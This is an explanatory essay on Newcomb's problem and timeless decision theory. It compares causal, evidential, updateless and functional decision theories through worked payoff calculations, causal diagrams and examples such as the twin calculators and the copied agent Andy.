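# Timeless decision theory and the link between past events, present choices and precommitment

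## What is Newcomb's problem, and why would anyone commit in advance?

Decision theory studies what an agent should do given its beliefs and aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, set out one such theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), in 2010. It addresses a dispute that began more than fifty years ago with a puzzle about two boxes. Philosophers disagree about what a person should choose when someone has already predicted the choice and acted on the prediction. According to TDT, an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its computation everywhere anyone runs or predicts it. On this view, the agent cannot treat an earlier prediction of its choice as fixed when it compares its options, although nothing travels back in time.

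### Two boxes and a prediction

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, thought up the puzzle in the early 1960s. A mutual friend told the philosopher Robert Nozick about it at a cocktail party. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick called it the most consequential party he had ever attended. He wrote about the puzzle in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which introduced it to other philosophers.

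*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes Newcomb's problem as a choice between two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The contents of the opaque box depend on a predictor who has been right about such choices 99% of the time. If the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, that box holds the million; otherwise, it is empty.

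The order of events matters a great deal. The predictor makes her forecast, fills the box or leaves it empty, and goes away. The agent chooses only afterwards, knowing that the predictor has already done all this.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking one box is based on expected utility, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, with dollars standing in for utility here. If the agent takes one box, there is a 99% chance that the predictor predicted this and put the million in, so she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, there is a 99% chance that the opaque box is empty, so she can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher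 expected utility whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, assuming equal accuracy for both kinds of chooser.

The case for taking both boxes does not depend on probabilities. If the million is in the box, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. Taking both is better by $1,000 in both cases. One act dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world. Under the dominance principle, one should never choose a dominated act.

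Nozick's article presented the problem as a conflict between these two principles, and philosophers are still divided. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% of the professional philosophers who responded favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

Dominance is a safe guide only where the states of the world do not depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His reasoning fails because whether he passes depends on whether he studies. Everyone in the debate can accept this restriction, but they disagree about which kind of dependence counts, because the agent's choice is strong evidence of what is in the opaque box but does not affect what is there.

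### Evidence and causes

The two standard decision theories give different answers to that question. Both rank acts by expected utility. For each possible state of the world, one multiplies the value of the outcome by the probability of that state *if the agent performs the act*, then adds up the results. The theories differ only in what the italicized words mean.

For these probabilities, evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability P(state | act), which measures how strongly learning of the act would support the belief that the state holds. The best act is then the one the agent would be happiest to learn they had performed. In Newcomb's problem, P(million | one box) is 0.99 and P(million | both boxes) is 0.01. These probabilities gave the earlier expected payoffs of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so the evidential theorist takes one box.

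Causal decision theory (CDT) reads the words as a claim about what the act would bring about. An early statement is Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote in May 1972, just after coming across Nozick's puzzle. He proposed replacing P(S | A) with P(A > S), the probability that if the agent did A, then S would follow:

u(A) = P(A > S₁) × u(S₁) + … + P(A > Sₙ) × u(Sₙ)

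His reason was that an act can be evidence for a good state of affairs without contributing to it, and that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to perform the act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal and published it in 1978.

For most everyday decisions the choice of reading makes no difference. Studying is evidence of passing because it helps to cause passing, so both theories send the student to his books. In Newcomb's problem they come apart. The agent's choice does not cause the prediction, so the causal theorist assigns the same probability, call it *p*, to the million being there whichever act she is considering:

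One box: *p* × $1,000,000

Both boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Whatever the value of *p*, the expected payoff from taking both boxes is exactly $1,000 higher than from taking one, so expected utility, read causally, now agrees with dominance. Stalnaker accepted an odd-looking consequence of this, which is that a person who has just taken both boxes should bet that she has missed the million, though if she had taken one box she should have bet that she had won it. He thought this gave her no reason for regret, because choosing differently would have changed the fair betting odds but not what was in the boxes.

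In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells defend taking both boxes without relying on the causal version of the dominance principle. They argue that this principle is false, offering counterexamples, and base their case on a different principle that ties rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value.

The puzzle can arise without a predictor who has uncanny powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people must each choose whether to cooperate without communicating. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If the two are psychological twins and know it, each one's choice is excellent evidence about the other's but has no influence on it, so each faces a Newcomb problem.

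One-boxers point out that they end up with the money. The philosopher David Lewis replied in a short 1981 article, *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was already unavailable when they chose. He argued that the predictor had reserved it for people who would behave irrationally, and that irrational behaviour unsurprisingly pays when someone predicts it well and rewards it.

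Lewis, a two-boxer, acknowledged that this reply has limits. He had hoped to show that any theory of rationality, including the one-boxer's, must allow for a predictor who knowingly enriches the irrational, but he found that it need not. If a predictor credibly announces that a certain choice will earn a million, that choice becomes rational by the one-boxer's evidential standard, so she can reward choices that are irrational by that standard only by surprise. Lewis called the result a standoff, because two-boxers can consistently deny that the one-boxers' wealth proves anything, and one-boxers can consistently disagree.

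### Binding oneself before the prediction

There is one point on which the two camps hardly differ, and it concerns what to do earlier.

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses knows that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors onto the rocks. He expects his judgement to fail when he hears it, so he has his crew plug their own ears and tie him to the mast. The ropes will prevent him from steering towards the song when he wants to. This is the standard example of precommitment, an earlier step that binds a later choice. The step may be a physical device, a contract with a penalty clause, or a resolution too firm to break.

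An agent who follows CDT also has a reason to commit in advance, even though she would take both boxes without a commitment. Suppose that the predictor will study her on Tuesday and that she will choose between the boxes on Wednesday. On Monday, a lawyer offers her a contract under which she forfeits $10,000 if she takes the transparent box. The predictor considers everything relevant about her, including contracts, so signing on Monday will help cause a prediction of one-boxing on Tuesday. If she signs, she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she does not, she will take both boxes and the predictor will probably foresee it, so she can expect $11,000. According to CDT, she should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the contract.

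Yudkowsky and Soares say that a CDT agent would eagerly accept such an offer. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says it is uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so.

Suppose instead that no lawyer appears on Monday. On Wednesday, after the predictor has gone, the same agent with the same values takes both boxes. If the lawyer turns up then with the contract, she will refuse to sign, because signing would now only cost her the $1,000 in the transparent box. She expects the opaque box to be empty, and on Monday she would have paid a large sum to become someone who leaves the $1,000 alone.

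She therefore lacks what economists and philosophers call dynamic consistency, meaning that when the time comes, she does not choose what she would earlier have wanted herself to choose. Unlike Ulysses, she has suffered no lapse, since her desires and her rule of reasoning are the same on both days, and she foresaw on Monday exactly what she would think on Wednesday.

### The fixity of the past

Her signature on Monday could help cause the prediction, because the prediction had not yet been made. By Wednesday it has been made, and she treats it as the same whichever box or boxes she takes. She is relying on the fixity of the past, the assumption that when an agent compares her options, everything that has already happened is the same under each of them.

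On Monday, the causal theorist gave the million a probability of 0.99 if she signed the contract and 0.01 if she did not. On Wednesday, she gives it the same probability, *p*, whether she takes one box or two. If she let the probability vary with her act as it did on Monday, the expected values would again be $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and she would have no reason to take both. An evidential theorist does let it vary, so in this problem she takes one box on Wednesday without needing a contract to bind her.

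Causal theorists usually derive the fixity of the past from a broader rule, which is to hold fixed whatever the act does not cause. *Decision-making under determinism*, an essay on Schwarz's website, gives the example of a twin who faced a similar decision yesterday. Your raising your arm today may be evidence that the twin raised theirs, but you have no causal control over what the twin did, so on the causal view you should hold it fixed. Since causes come before their effects, the rule covers the whole of the past, though Stalnaker made an explicit exception for backwards causation, if there is any. *Decision, causality, and predetermination* describes a related idea, in which the value of an option depends on how things turn out in possible situations that match the actual one in every fact the decision does not causally affect.

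The rule faces a problem if the laws of nature are deterministic. In that case, the distant past and the laws together settle what the agent will do, and she has no causal control over either. *Decision-making under determinism* observes that she cannot hold both fixed and still suppose that she chooses differently. When she compares her options, she must therefore let at least one of them vary, even though she causes neither, and causal theorists need to explain which.

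Causal decision theorists have an answer to the charge of inconsistency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can grant that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, and that an agent who arrives unprepared has made a mistake. They can still hold that taking both boxes on Wednesday is rational given the agent's circumstances, including her past mistakes. On this view, how to prepare on Monday and what to choose on Wednesday are separate questions with different answers, and an agent who answers both correctly may well end up poor.

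Many people find this hard to accept, including some who are not evidential theorists. When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were reasoning from evidence. The others argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the million was there, and they applied the same argument to the choice itself.

TDT provides a theoretical basis for that instinct. Yudkowsky argued that the agent should one-box on Wednesday even without a contract, because the predictor made its forecast by modelling the same computation that the agent is now carrying out. Yudkowsky and Soares list David Gauthier (1994), Gary Drescher (2006) and Wei Dai (2009) among those who had explored similar ideas. Their 2017 paper restated the approach as functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT. They claim that agents who follow FDT don't need binding precommitments, since they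 can adopt the best predisposition at the moment of choice.

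## How does timeless decision theory evaluate a choice that has already been predicted?

Causal and timeless decision theorists can agree on every physical fact about Newcomb's problem, including the order of events, but they disagree about what an agent should vary when she asks what would happen if she took only one box. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) answers by changing the causal diagram, a standard tool in statistics. He introduces the change with an example that has no boxes or predictor.

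### Two calculators and one sum

One calculator is in Mongolia and another is on Neptune. At 5 p.m. on Tuesday, each will calculate 678 × 987 and display the result. They are too far apart for a signal from one to reach the other in time. Beforehand, you inspect both machines transistor by transistor and confirm that they work and hold the same two numbers. You don't do the multiplication yourself, but someone trustworthy tells you the answer is either 669186 or 669168.

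You might now give 669186 and 669168 each a 50% chance of appearing in Mongolia, and the same on Neptune. But you would expect the two displays to match, so, as Yudkowsky points out, you would not pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168. If the displays were independent, that outcome would have a 25% chance and the ticket would be worth $25.

This is hard to draw in an ordinary causal diagram, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The version that Yudkowsky uses, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, assumes the Markov condition. Roughly, if neither of two variables affects the other, they should be independent once you have observed everything that causes them. Suppose that someone rolls a die, seals the number in two envelopes and sends one to Mongolia and one to Neptune, where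 helpers each roll their own die and add the result. The two totals are correlated, but once you open an envelope and see the first roll, knowing the total in Mongolia no longer helps you predict the total on Neptune.

In the calculator example, unlike the envelope one, you have inspected all the physical causes and you still expect the displays to match. You do not know the result of the arithmetic because you have not worked it out, although it follows from things you already know. This kind of ignorance is usually called logical uncertainty.

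Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the product of 678 and 987 itself, with an arrow to each display. You don't know the product, so you can't say what either display will show, but you expect them to agree because both depend on it. If you see 669186 in Mongolia, you can infer the product, and from that the display on Neptune, although nothing has travelled between them. Each display also has an arrow from its own machine, because a faulty transistor could make it show the wrong number.

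Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a short summary he posted on the internet forum LessWrong, adds a case in which three calculators compute 123 × 456. Two show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086. You would treat all three displays as evidence about the true product and conclude that the third calculator had probably made an error. People reason the same way about an unseen physical cause when they have several imperfect readings of it.

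Yudkowsky says that the added node represents a person's uncertainty. It does not require numbers to physically affect calculators, and he makes no claim about whether computations exist in some realm of their own. He does insist on distinguishing an algorithm from a computation. "Multiply by 987" is an algorithm, whose result depends on its input. The computation 678 × 987 has its input filled in, so it has only one result. Two working machines that run the same computation must therefore give the same answer, though they can give different answers if they run the same algorithm on different inputs.

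### Andy at 7 a.m. and at 8 a.m.

The next example replaces the calculators with a person making a decision. Andy is an uploaded human, a mind that runs on a computer, so other people can make an exact copy of him and run it. He arrives for an experiment at 7 a.m., and the experimenters immediately copy him and his surroundings. They put the copy through the experiment, in which a recording explains Newcomb's problem and says that the experimenters have already filled the opaque box or left it empty. They then put $1,000,000 in the original Andy's opaque box if the copy took only one box, and leave it empty if the copy took both. At 8 a.m. the original Andy hears the same recording and makes his choice.

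By then the contents of the box are settled, and no physical action Andy takes at 8 a.m. can affect them, so the causal theorist's usual premise holds. But unless the hardware fails, the original cannot choose differently from the copy, for the same reason that the calculators cannot display different products.

An observer diagramming the experiment would start with the physical causes. Andy's state at 7 a.m. has one arrow to the simulation and another to his choice at 8 a.m. The simulation has an arrow to the box, and both the box and the choice have arrows to the payoff. If the observer examined Andy's 7 a.m. state completely but could not work out what he would decide, she would, like the person with the calculators, have observed the common cause and still expect the simulation and the choice to match. So Yudkowsky adds a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with one arrow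 to the simulation and one to the choice, and calls the result a timeless decision diagram.

Yudkowsky also proposes that Andy should use this diagram himself. An observer who thinks Andy is 60% likely to take one box should think the million is 60% likely to be there. If Andy makes a rough guess about his own choice before he has finished thinking, his two probabilities should match in the same way. At this stage the diagram only describes beliefs, and Yudkowsky says someone could accept it without accepting his theory of choice.

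### Where the causal theorist makes the cut

A causal decision theorist who uses Pearl's diagrams evaluates an act by performing what Pearl calls an intervention. As *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes it, she finds the node for the act, cuts its connections to its causal ancestors, sets it to the value she is considering, and follows the remaining arrows forward to see what else changes.

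This is a sensible way to think about experiments. Wet pavement is evidence of rain, but if a researcher wets the pavement with a hose, she can no longer infer anything about the weather from its wetness. The cut removes the arrow from rain to pavement, so setting the pavement to "wet" does not change the probability of rain.

In Andy's case, the causal theorist cuts at the physical choice at 8 a.m., while the timeless theorist cuts at the node for the computation. The table shows what each theorist changes when supposing that Andy takes one box.

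| | Causal theorist sets the 8 a.m. choice to "one box" | Timeless theorist sets the computation's output to "one box" |
|---|---|---|
| Andy's state at 7 a.m. | As before | As before |
| The simulation's choice | As before | One box |
| The opaque box | Same probability of being full as before | Full |
| Andy's choice at 8 a.m. | One box | One box |

Causal decision theory cuts a choice off from its causes, which is safe only if those causes have no other route to the outcome. Yudkowsky compares the choice to a clinical trial in which researchers assign patients to treatments by tossing a coin. If doctors chose instead, whatever led them to pick a patient might also be related to the patient's chances of recovery. A coin toss has causes too, but they have no connection with anyone's health. In Newcomb's problem, the causes of the choice do have another route to the outcome, because the predictor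 studied them before filling the box.

Yudkowsky gives the example of Bob, a causal decision theorist who watches a thousand games in which the predictor is always right. When the next player takes one box, Bob infers that it contains a million dollars. But when Bob himself plays, he switches to a diagram in which the player's choice has no causes and no connection with the box. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should think he is a special case, when the diagram he abandoned predicted all the earlier games. He also objects that Bob is imagining one computation with two different outputs, which is logically impossible.

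Bob can also lose money because of his diagram in another way. Suppose the predictor has filled the box in 63 of 100 past games, and Bob takes 63% as his probability that it is full now. A third button lets him take both boxes and stake $100 on a bet that returns $500 if the opaque box is full. He values the bet at 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so he presses the button. But the predictor foresaw that Bob would take both boxes and left the opaque box empty, so he loses his stake. He can avoid this if he forecasts his own decision before evaluating his options, much as Stalnaker's two-boxer bets that she has missed the million. Yudkowsky concedes that a causal agent who knows in advance what he will do gets the right figure for that act, but objects that Bob has to know his decision before he can make it wisely.

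Yudkowsky states the causal theorists' reply. To find out what taking one box does, they imagine a force unknown to the predictor pressing the "one box" button for a two-boxer. The two-boxer would then get nothing, as the causal calculation implies. Timeless theorists can accept this result, but they deny that this is the right situation to imagine when the agent's own reasoning will press the button, since the predictor took that reasoning into account. A causal theorist can answer that the money does not depend on why the button is pressed. The argument over the diagrams therefore comes back to what an agent controls, although it is now clear where in the diagram the two theories differ.

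### The rule and its formula

For each available act, an agent who follows TDT asks what the world would be like if her current computation had that act as its output wherever anyone runs or simulates it. She then performs the act with the best expected result.

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* contains a formula for this. In Stalnaker's notation, where A > S means that if A were so then S would follow, an agent should choose the act *a* that gives the highest value of

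u(*a*) = P(C = *a* > O₁ | K) × u(O₁) + … + P(C = *a* > Oₙ | K) × u(Oₙ)

O₁ to Oₙ are the possible outcomes, C is the output of the computation the agent is running, and K is the rest of what the agent knows about the world. This formula uses C = *a* where Stalnaker's formula for causal decision theory uses the physical act. The agent finds the probabilities by surgery on the diagram, setting the node for C to *a* and working out what follows.

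The phrase "this very computation" makes the formula refer to itself, since C is the result of evaluating the formula. The agent doesn't need to know C beforehand. It only needs a way to refer to it, just as one can refer to the product of 678 and 987 without knowing what it is. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene that shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

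The agent takes the starting state of the computation as given and varies only its output. Andy's upbringing, temperament and beliefs at 7 a.m. explain why he is running this computation rather than another. Because he has already accounted for them, he does not treat his decision as new evidence about his childhood. Yudkowsky connects this with free will in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He says that education and upbringing can determine which person makes a decision, but that person still chooses what to do.

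### Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor

Suppose the predictor is right with probability *q*, whichever choice the agent makes, and dollars again stand in for utility. The agent first sets C to "one box". Her body then takes one box, and with probability *q* the predictor foresaw this and put the million in the opaque box. Next she sets C to "both boxes". With probability *q* the predictor foresaw that and left the opaque box empty, and with probability 1 − *q* the predictor was wrong and the million is there.

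One box: *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × $0 = $1,000,000*q*

Both boxes: *q* × $1,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,001,000 = $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − *q*)

Taking one box is better when 1,000,000*q* is greater than 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *q*). Collecting the terms in *q* gives 2,000,000*q* > 1,001,000, or *q* > 0.5005, which is the 50.05% threshold given earlier.

| Accuracy (*q*) | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
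| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

At an accuracy of 0.5, the forecast is no better than a coin toss, and taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. Under causal decision theory, taking both is worth $1,000 more at any accuracy. The threshold is so close to 0.5 because the prize in the opaque box is a thousand times larger than the sum in the transparent one.

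How accurate a predictor must be depends on the payoffs. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. They think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is guaranteed to make the same choice as you 90% of the time. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The opponent has to match you more than 75% of the time for cooperating to be better, so a predictor that is more than accurate enough to justify one-boxing might not be accurate enough to justify cooperation.

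Evidential decision theory gives the same figures for Newcomb's problem, but it has difficulties that the timeless calculation avoids. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an evidential agent who is already certain she will take one box cannot evaluate taking both, because a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. Near-certainty can also cause trouble. Soares and Fallenstein describe a machine that is almost sure to take the worse of its options and would take the better one only if cosmic rays disturbed its circuits. Taking the better option would be strong evidence of damage, so the machine may reject it. A timeless agent supposes that its output is different without asking what fault would have caused the difference.

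An agent who follows the theory can foresee that she will take one box, so she should be 99% confident that the million is there. A natural objection is that she might as well take the transparent box too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she is confident only because her decision procedure outputs "one box". To evaluate taking both, she has to imagine the procedure with a different output, and in that case the predictor would very probably have left the opaque box empty. Her 99% is a belief about what is actually in the box, so she cannot carry it over unchanged into the comparison, although a causal theorist thinks she should.

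### Predictors who do not run a copy

Exact copying makes the structure of the problem easy to see, but a predictor could predict a choice without it. Yudkowsky recalls the story of the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, whose schoolteacher told him to add the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw at once that the answer was 5050, without adding them one by one. In the same way, a predictor might work out what Andy will decide without following every step of his thinking. She could ignore the colour of the walls, for instance, if it plays no part in his reasons for choosing.

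If the predictor's shortcut is certain to give the same answer as Andy's own reasoning, Yudkowsky treats the two as one computation and leaves the diagram unchanged. A predictor who makes, say, one error in a thousand games is harder to represent, because a single node for both computations would imply that they never differ. Two unconnected nodes would make the computations independent, so nobody could infer anything about the box from Andy's choice.

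Yudkowsky's solution is to draw an arrow from the node for Andy's computation to a separate node for the forecast, and to use the accuracy *q* to set the probability of each forecast given each output. The arrow points this way because changing Andy's computation would lead the predictor to change her forecast, but changing her forecasting method would not alter what Andy does.

Yudkowsky admits that this reasoning is "somewhat ad-hoc". Pearl's diagrams represent physical mechanisms, in which each step can introduce fresh uncertainty. In mathematics, by contrast, someone who knows that A is true and can follow the proofs from A to B and from B to C has nothing more to learn about C. Yudkowsky says that a proper treatment of physical and mathematical uncertainty together is beyond the scope of his paper. He adds that the theory will need a better solution if someone can show that the arrow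 leads to absurd results.

This is probably good enough for Newcomb's problem, because the calculation uses only *q* and the direction of the arrow from what is known about the predictor. It is less satisfactory when two agents predict each other. A change in either agent's computation would then change the other's forecast, so the argument supports arrows in both directions, but causal diagrams of this kind do not allow loops.

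The paper also lacks a complete algorithm. Yudkowsky describes the procedure in words and says he is delaying the formal version because he wants to add steps related to ratifiability. This is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea that a rational choice should still look best to someone who supposes that she has finally decided on it. The paper ends without presenting the algorithm, so the most explicit statement of the rule is the formula in the forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky acknowledges there that he has no general method for drawing diagrams in which computations depend on one another or reason about one another without exact simulation. He argues that even a partial method of deriving "what would happen if" judgements is an improvement, because causal decision theory usually takes them all as given.

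### What UDT and FDT changed

Yudkowsky wrote his 2009 summary as a follow-up to a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai on the same forum. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) wrote that there was little hope of seeing TDT in print soon, so he had put together an alternative from ideas in the forum's discussions and some of his own, which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). FDT followed in 2017. In all three theories, the agent chooses the output of a piece of reasoning and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The theories differ formally in what she varies, how she works out its consequences, and how she uses her observations.

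| | What the agent varies | How she works out the consequences | What she does with observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | The output of the computation she is running | Surgery on a causal diagram with added nodes for computations | Updates her probabilities on them |
| UDT (2009) | The output of her program for the input she has received | Deduction about the programs that might describe the world | Uses them only as the input |
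| FDT | The output of her decision function for the input she has received | Surgery on a graph of causal and logical dependence | Uses them only as the input |

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a computer program, S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and everything it has sensed, and must return an output Y. Dai treats the physical world as a larger program that calls S at various points. The consequences of returning Y are whatever happens in the larger program if S returns Y on input X. They also include what happens in any other program that contains a logically equivalent copy of S, so a predictor's model of the agent needs no special treatment. This approach doesn't use a causal diagram, so it doesn't have to specify where to cut one.

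S is usually unsure which program describes the world and how that program will run. Dai gives S a list of candidate programs, a utility function over their possible histories, and a subroutine that estimates how likely each combination of histories is if S returns a given output Y. S then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

Dai also departs from TDT in how his program, S, learns. After an observation, an ordinary agent discards the possibilities that conflict with it and adjusts the probabilities of the rest. S never does this explicitly. It keeps its original list of candidate programs and chooses the output for input X that would be best across the whole list. If a candidate program never calls S with X and contains nothing that depends on S's answer, the choice makes no difference there and S can ignore that program.

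This often has the same effect as ordinary learning, as Dai shows with an urn of five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time without replacing them, and before each draw S states the probability that the next ball will be red. A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose the first ball is red. Of the possible drawing orders that begin with a red ball, four in nine have another red ball next, so S gets the best average score by answering 4/9 when its input is "red". An agent who updated on the first draw would give the same answer. The two methods can give different answers when S's answer to one input also matters in situations where S receives a different input, for example because a predictor in those situations acts on a forecast of that answer.

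In the 2009 post, S chooses an output for one input at a time. A follow-up post in February 2010 replaced this with choosing a whole strategy at once, a change described in its title as fixing a bug. Later accounts of UDT therefore usually describe it as a theory about policies, which are rules that specify an action for each possible observation.

FDT keeps the diagrams of TDT but treats observations in much the same way as UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares write the causal and functional rules in parallel, and in each case the agent should choose the act *a* with the highest value:

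CDT: E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

E(V) is the expected value of the outcome, "do" stands for Pearl's surgery, and *x* is what the agent has observed. P contains her probabilities, and G is the graph of what depends on what. The causal agent updates on *x* and intervenes on her physical act. The functional agent intervenes on the output of her decision function for the input *x*. Her observation determines which node she intervenes on, but she does not use it to rule out possibilities. This matters when she sees the contents of the box before choosing. In the standard problem she sees nothing relevant beforehand, and the calculation is the same as in TDT.

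In the published formula, the agent chooses among acts. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which the agent chooses among policies, which gives different results in some problems with several agents but not in any that their paper discusses. They also drop Yudkowsky's label "Platonic" for the output of a computation and take no position on what kind of thing a computation is. They use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation between a decision function and everything that computes or models it.

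The 2017 paper supplies the explicit procedure that the 2010 paper deferred, but the procedure needs the graph G as an input. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a general way to suppose that any mathematical statement is true and work out what else would then hold. They could not define one, so they assume the agent already has a graph showing how a change in her decision function's output would affect everything else. Pearl had explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for logical dependence when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Dai had left a similar gap eight years earlier, when he relied on a "mathematical intuition" subroutine without specifying how it worked. The gap doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, because whoever poses the problem specifies what the prediction depends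 on.

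## Does the present choice change the past?

A timeless agent supposes that the opaque box is full if she takes one box and empty if she takes both, even though the predictor has already filled it or left it empty. Yudkowsky says her choice does not change the past, although it sounds that way to many people, and does not change the future either. He wants decision theorists to say that choices determine outcomes instead of saying that choices change them.

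### Change and determination

If an egg is whole at 7 a.m. and broken at 8 a.m., we say it has changed because we treat it as the same egg at both times. But the egg has only one state at 8 a.m., and there is no second kind of time in which that state could first be "whole" and later be "broken". Yudkowsky says the same of every event, past or future, so nobody changes the future in the way that a fall changes an egg.

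He also explains why people still feel that they change the future all the time. Each part of the world has what he calls a future in isolation, which is what will happen to it if nothing outside interferes. A pan of milk on a lit stove, left to itself, will boil over. When the cook turns off the gas, the pan's future in isolation really does change, and the milk will now cool. But the cook, the stove and the pan also belong to a larger system, in which the cook was going to turn off the gas all along. People who think they have changed the future of the whole world have changed only their prediction of it, which left out their own actions.

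Yudkowsky sees a similar omission in ordinary causal diagrams. Pearl's interventions need someone outside the diagram to set a variable. A diagram of the entire universe, including every experimenter, would leave nobody outside to do this. He prefers a decision theory that treats the agent as part of the world.

In a deterministic world, the future has only one value, but it still depends on what people decide unless something forces the same outcome whatever they decide. Yudkowsky describes a world where this happens, and where a fatalist would be right to conclude that there is no point in deciding anything. An alien author has written a novel and uses hidden machines to make living people act it out. The author has decreed the Second World War, so if Hitler refuses his part, the machines alter his mind or fill some other German with the same ambitions.

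He also asks why the past does not trouble people in the same way. Nobody can change what they ate for breakfast this morning, yet we still say they chose it. We also blame a murderer for a decision nobody can now change. An outcome can therefore have only one value and still depend on someone's decision.

A causal theorist can accept all of this but disagrees when Yudkowsky applies the word "determine" to the box. His own account of control makes that step look harder to justify than he suggests. He describes control as a relation between two parts of the world and says that nothing can control a part whose future in isolation never changes. Once the predictor has closed the box and left, the box in isolation will go on holding whatever it holds. Nothing the agent does at 8 a.m. changes that, so by this test her act does not control the contents.

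An earlier run of the agent's computation controlled the box's contents, because the predictor modelled her and then filled the box or left it empty based on the result. Yudkowsky can say that her decision determines the contents if "her decision" means the output of that computation, which determines both the prediction and her act. A causal theorist uses the phrase to mean an event in the agent's brain at 8 a.m., which had no effect on anything earlier.

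### A prize that depends on a prime number

In one version of Newcomb's problem, a mathematical fact seems to fix the prize. Yudkowsky takes this version from Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 magazine column on mathematical games. Both boxes are transparent, and the second contains a piece of paper with a large whole number on it. The agent wins $1,000,000 if the number is prime, but she does not know whether it is and cannot test it. The predictor chose a prime number if it expected her to take only the second box, and a composite number otherwise. Yudkowsky quotes Gardner's remark that nobody can turn a prime number into a composite one by an act of will.

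Yudkowsky agrees that nothing anyone does can change whether a number is prime, because that is the output of a fixed calculation. But he adds that an agent's decision is also the output of a fixed calculation, so nothing she does can change her decision either. People do not usually conclude from this that they have no say in what they decide.

This answers the objection that a mathematical fact is too fixed to depend on a choice, but it does not show that the prize depends on *this* choice. Testing whether a number is prime involves no reasoning about boxes, so the agent's computation is not part of the test. The agent's choice is connected to the prize through the predictor, who decided which number to write.

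A later puzzle, *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*, puts the number 1033 in the box, which is prime whatever anyone does. When a timeless agent supposes that she takes both boxes, she can suppose that the predictor would have written a different number, such as 1035, which is divisible by 5, rather than that 1033 is composite. The arithmetic is then the same under both options, and only the written number differs. But she can see the number, so she has to suppose that something she observes is false, which raises a separate problem about what an agent should do with her observations.

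### Worlds that cannot happen

If an agent's beliefs and decision procedure are exact and deterministic, she will make only one decision, but she still has to imagine making the others to compare them. Yudkowsky says every imagined decision except one involves a logical impossibility, because it gives her computation an output it does not have. He admits that this applies to his own theory. A timeless agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so when she considers taking both, she imagines an output her procedure never produces.

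He claims she has an advantage because of what she can tell while still deciding. In the calculator example, someone who has not done the sum can sensibly consider either answer, even though one is impossible, but can already rule out the two displays being different.

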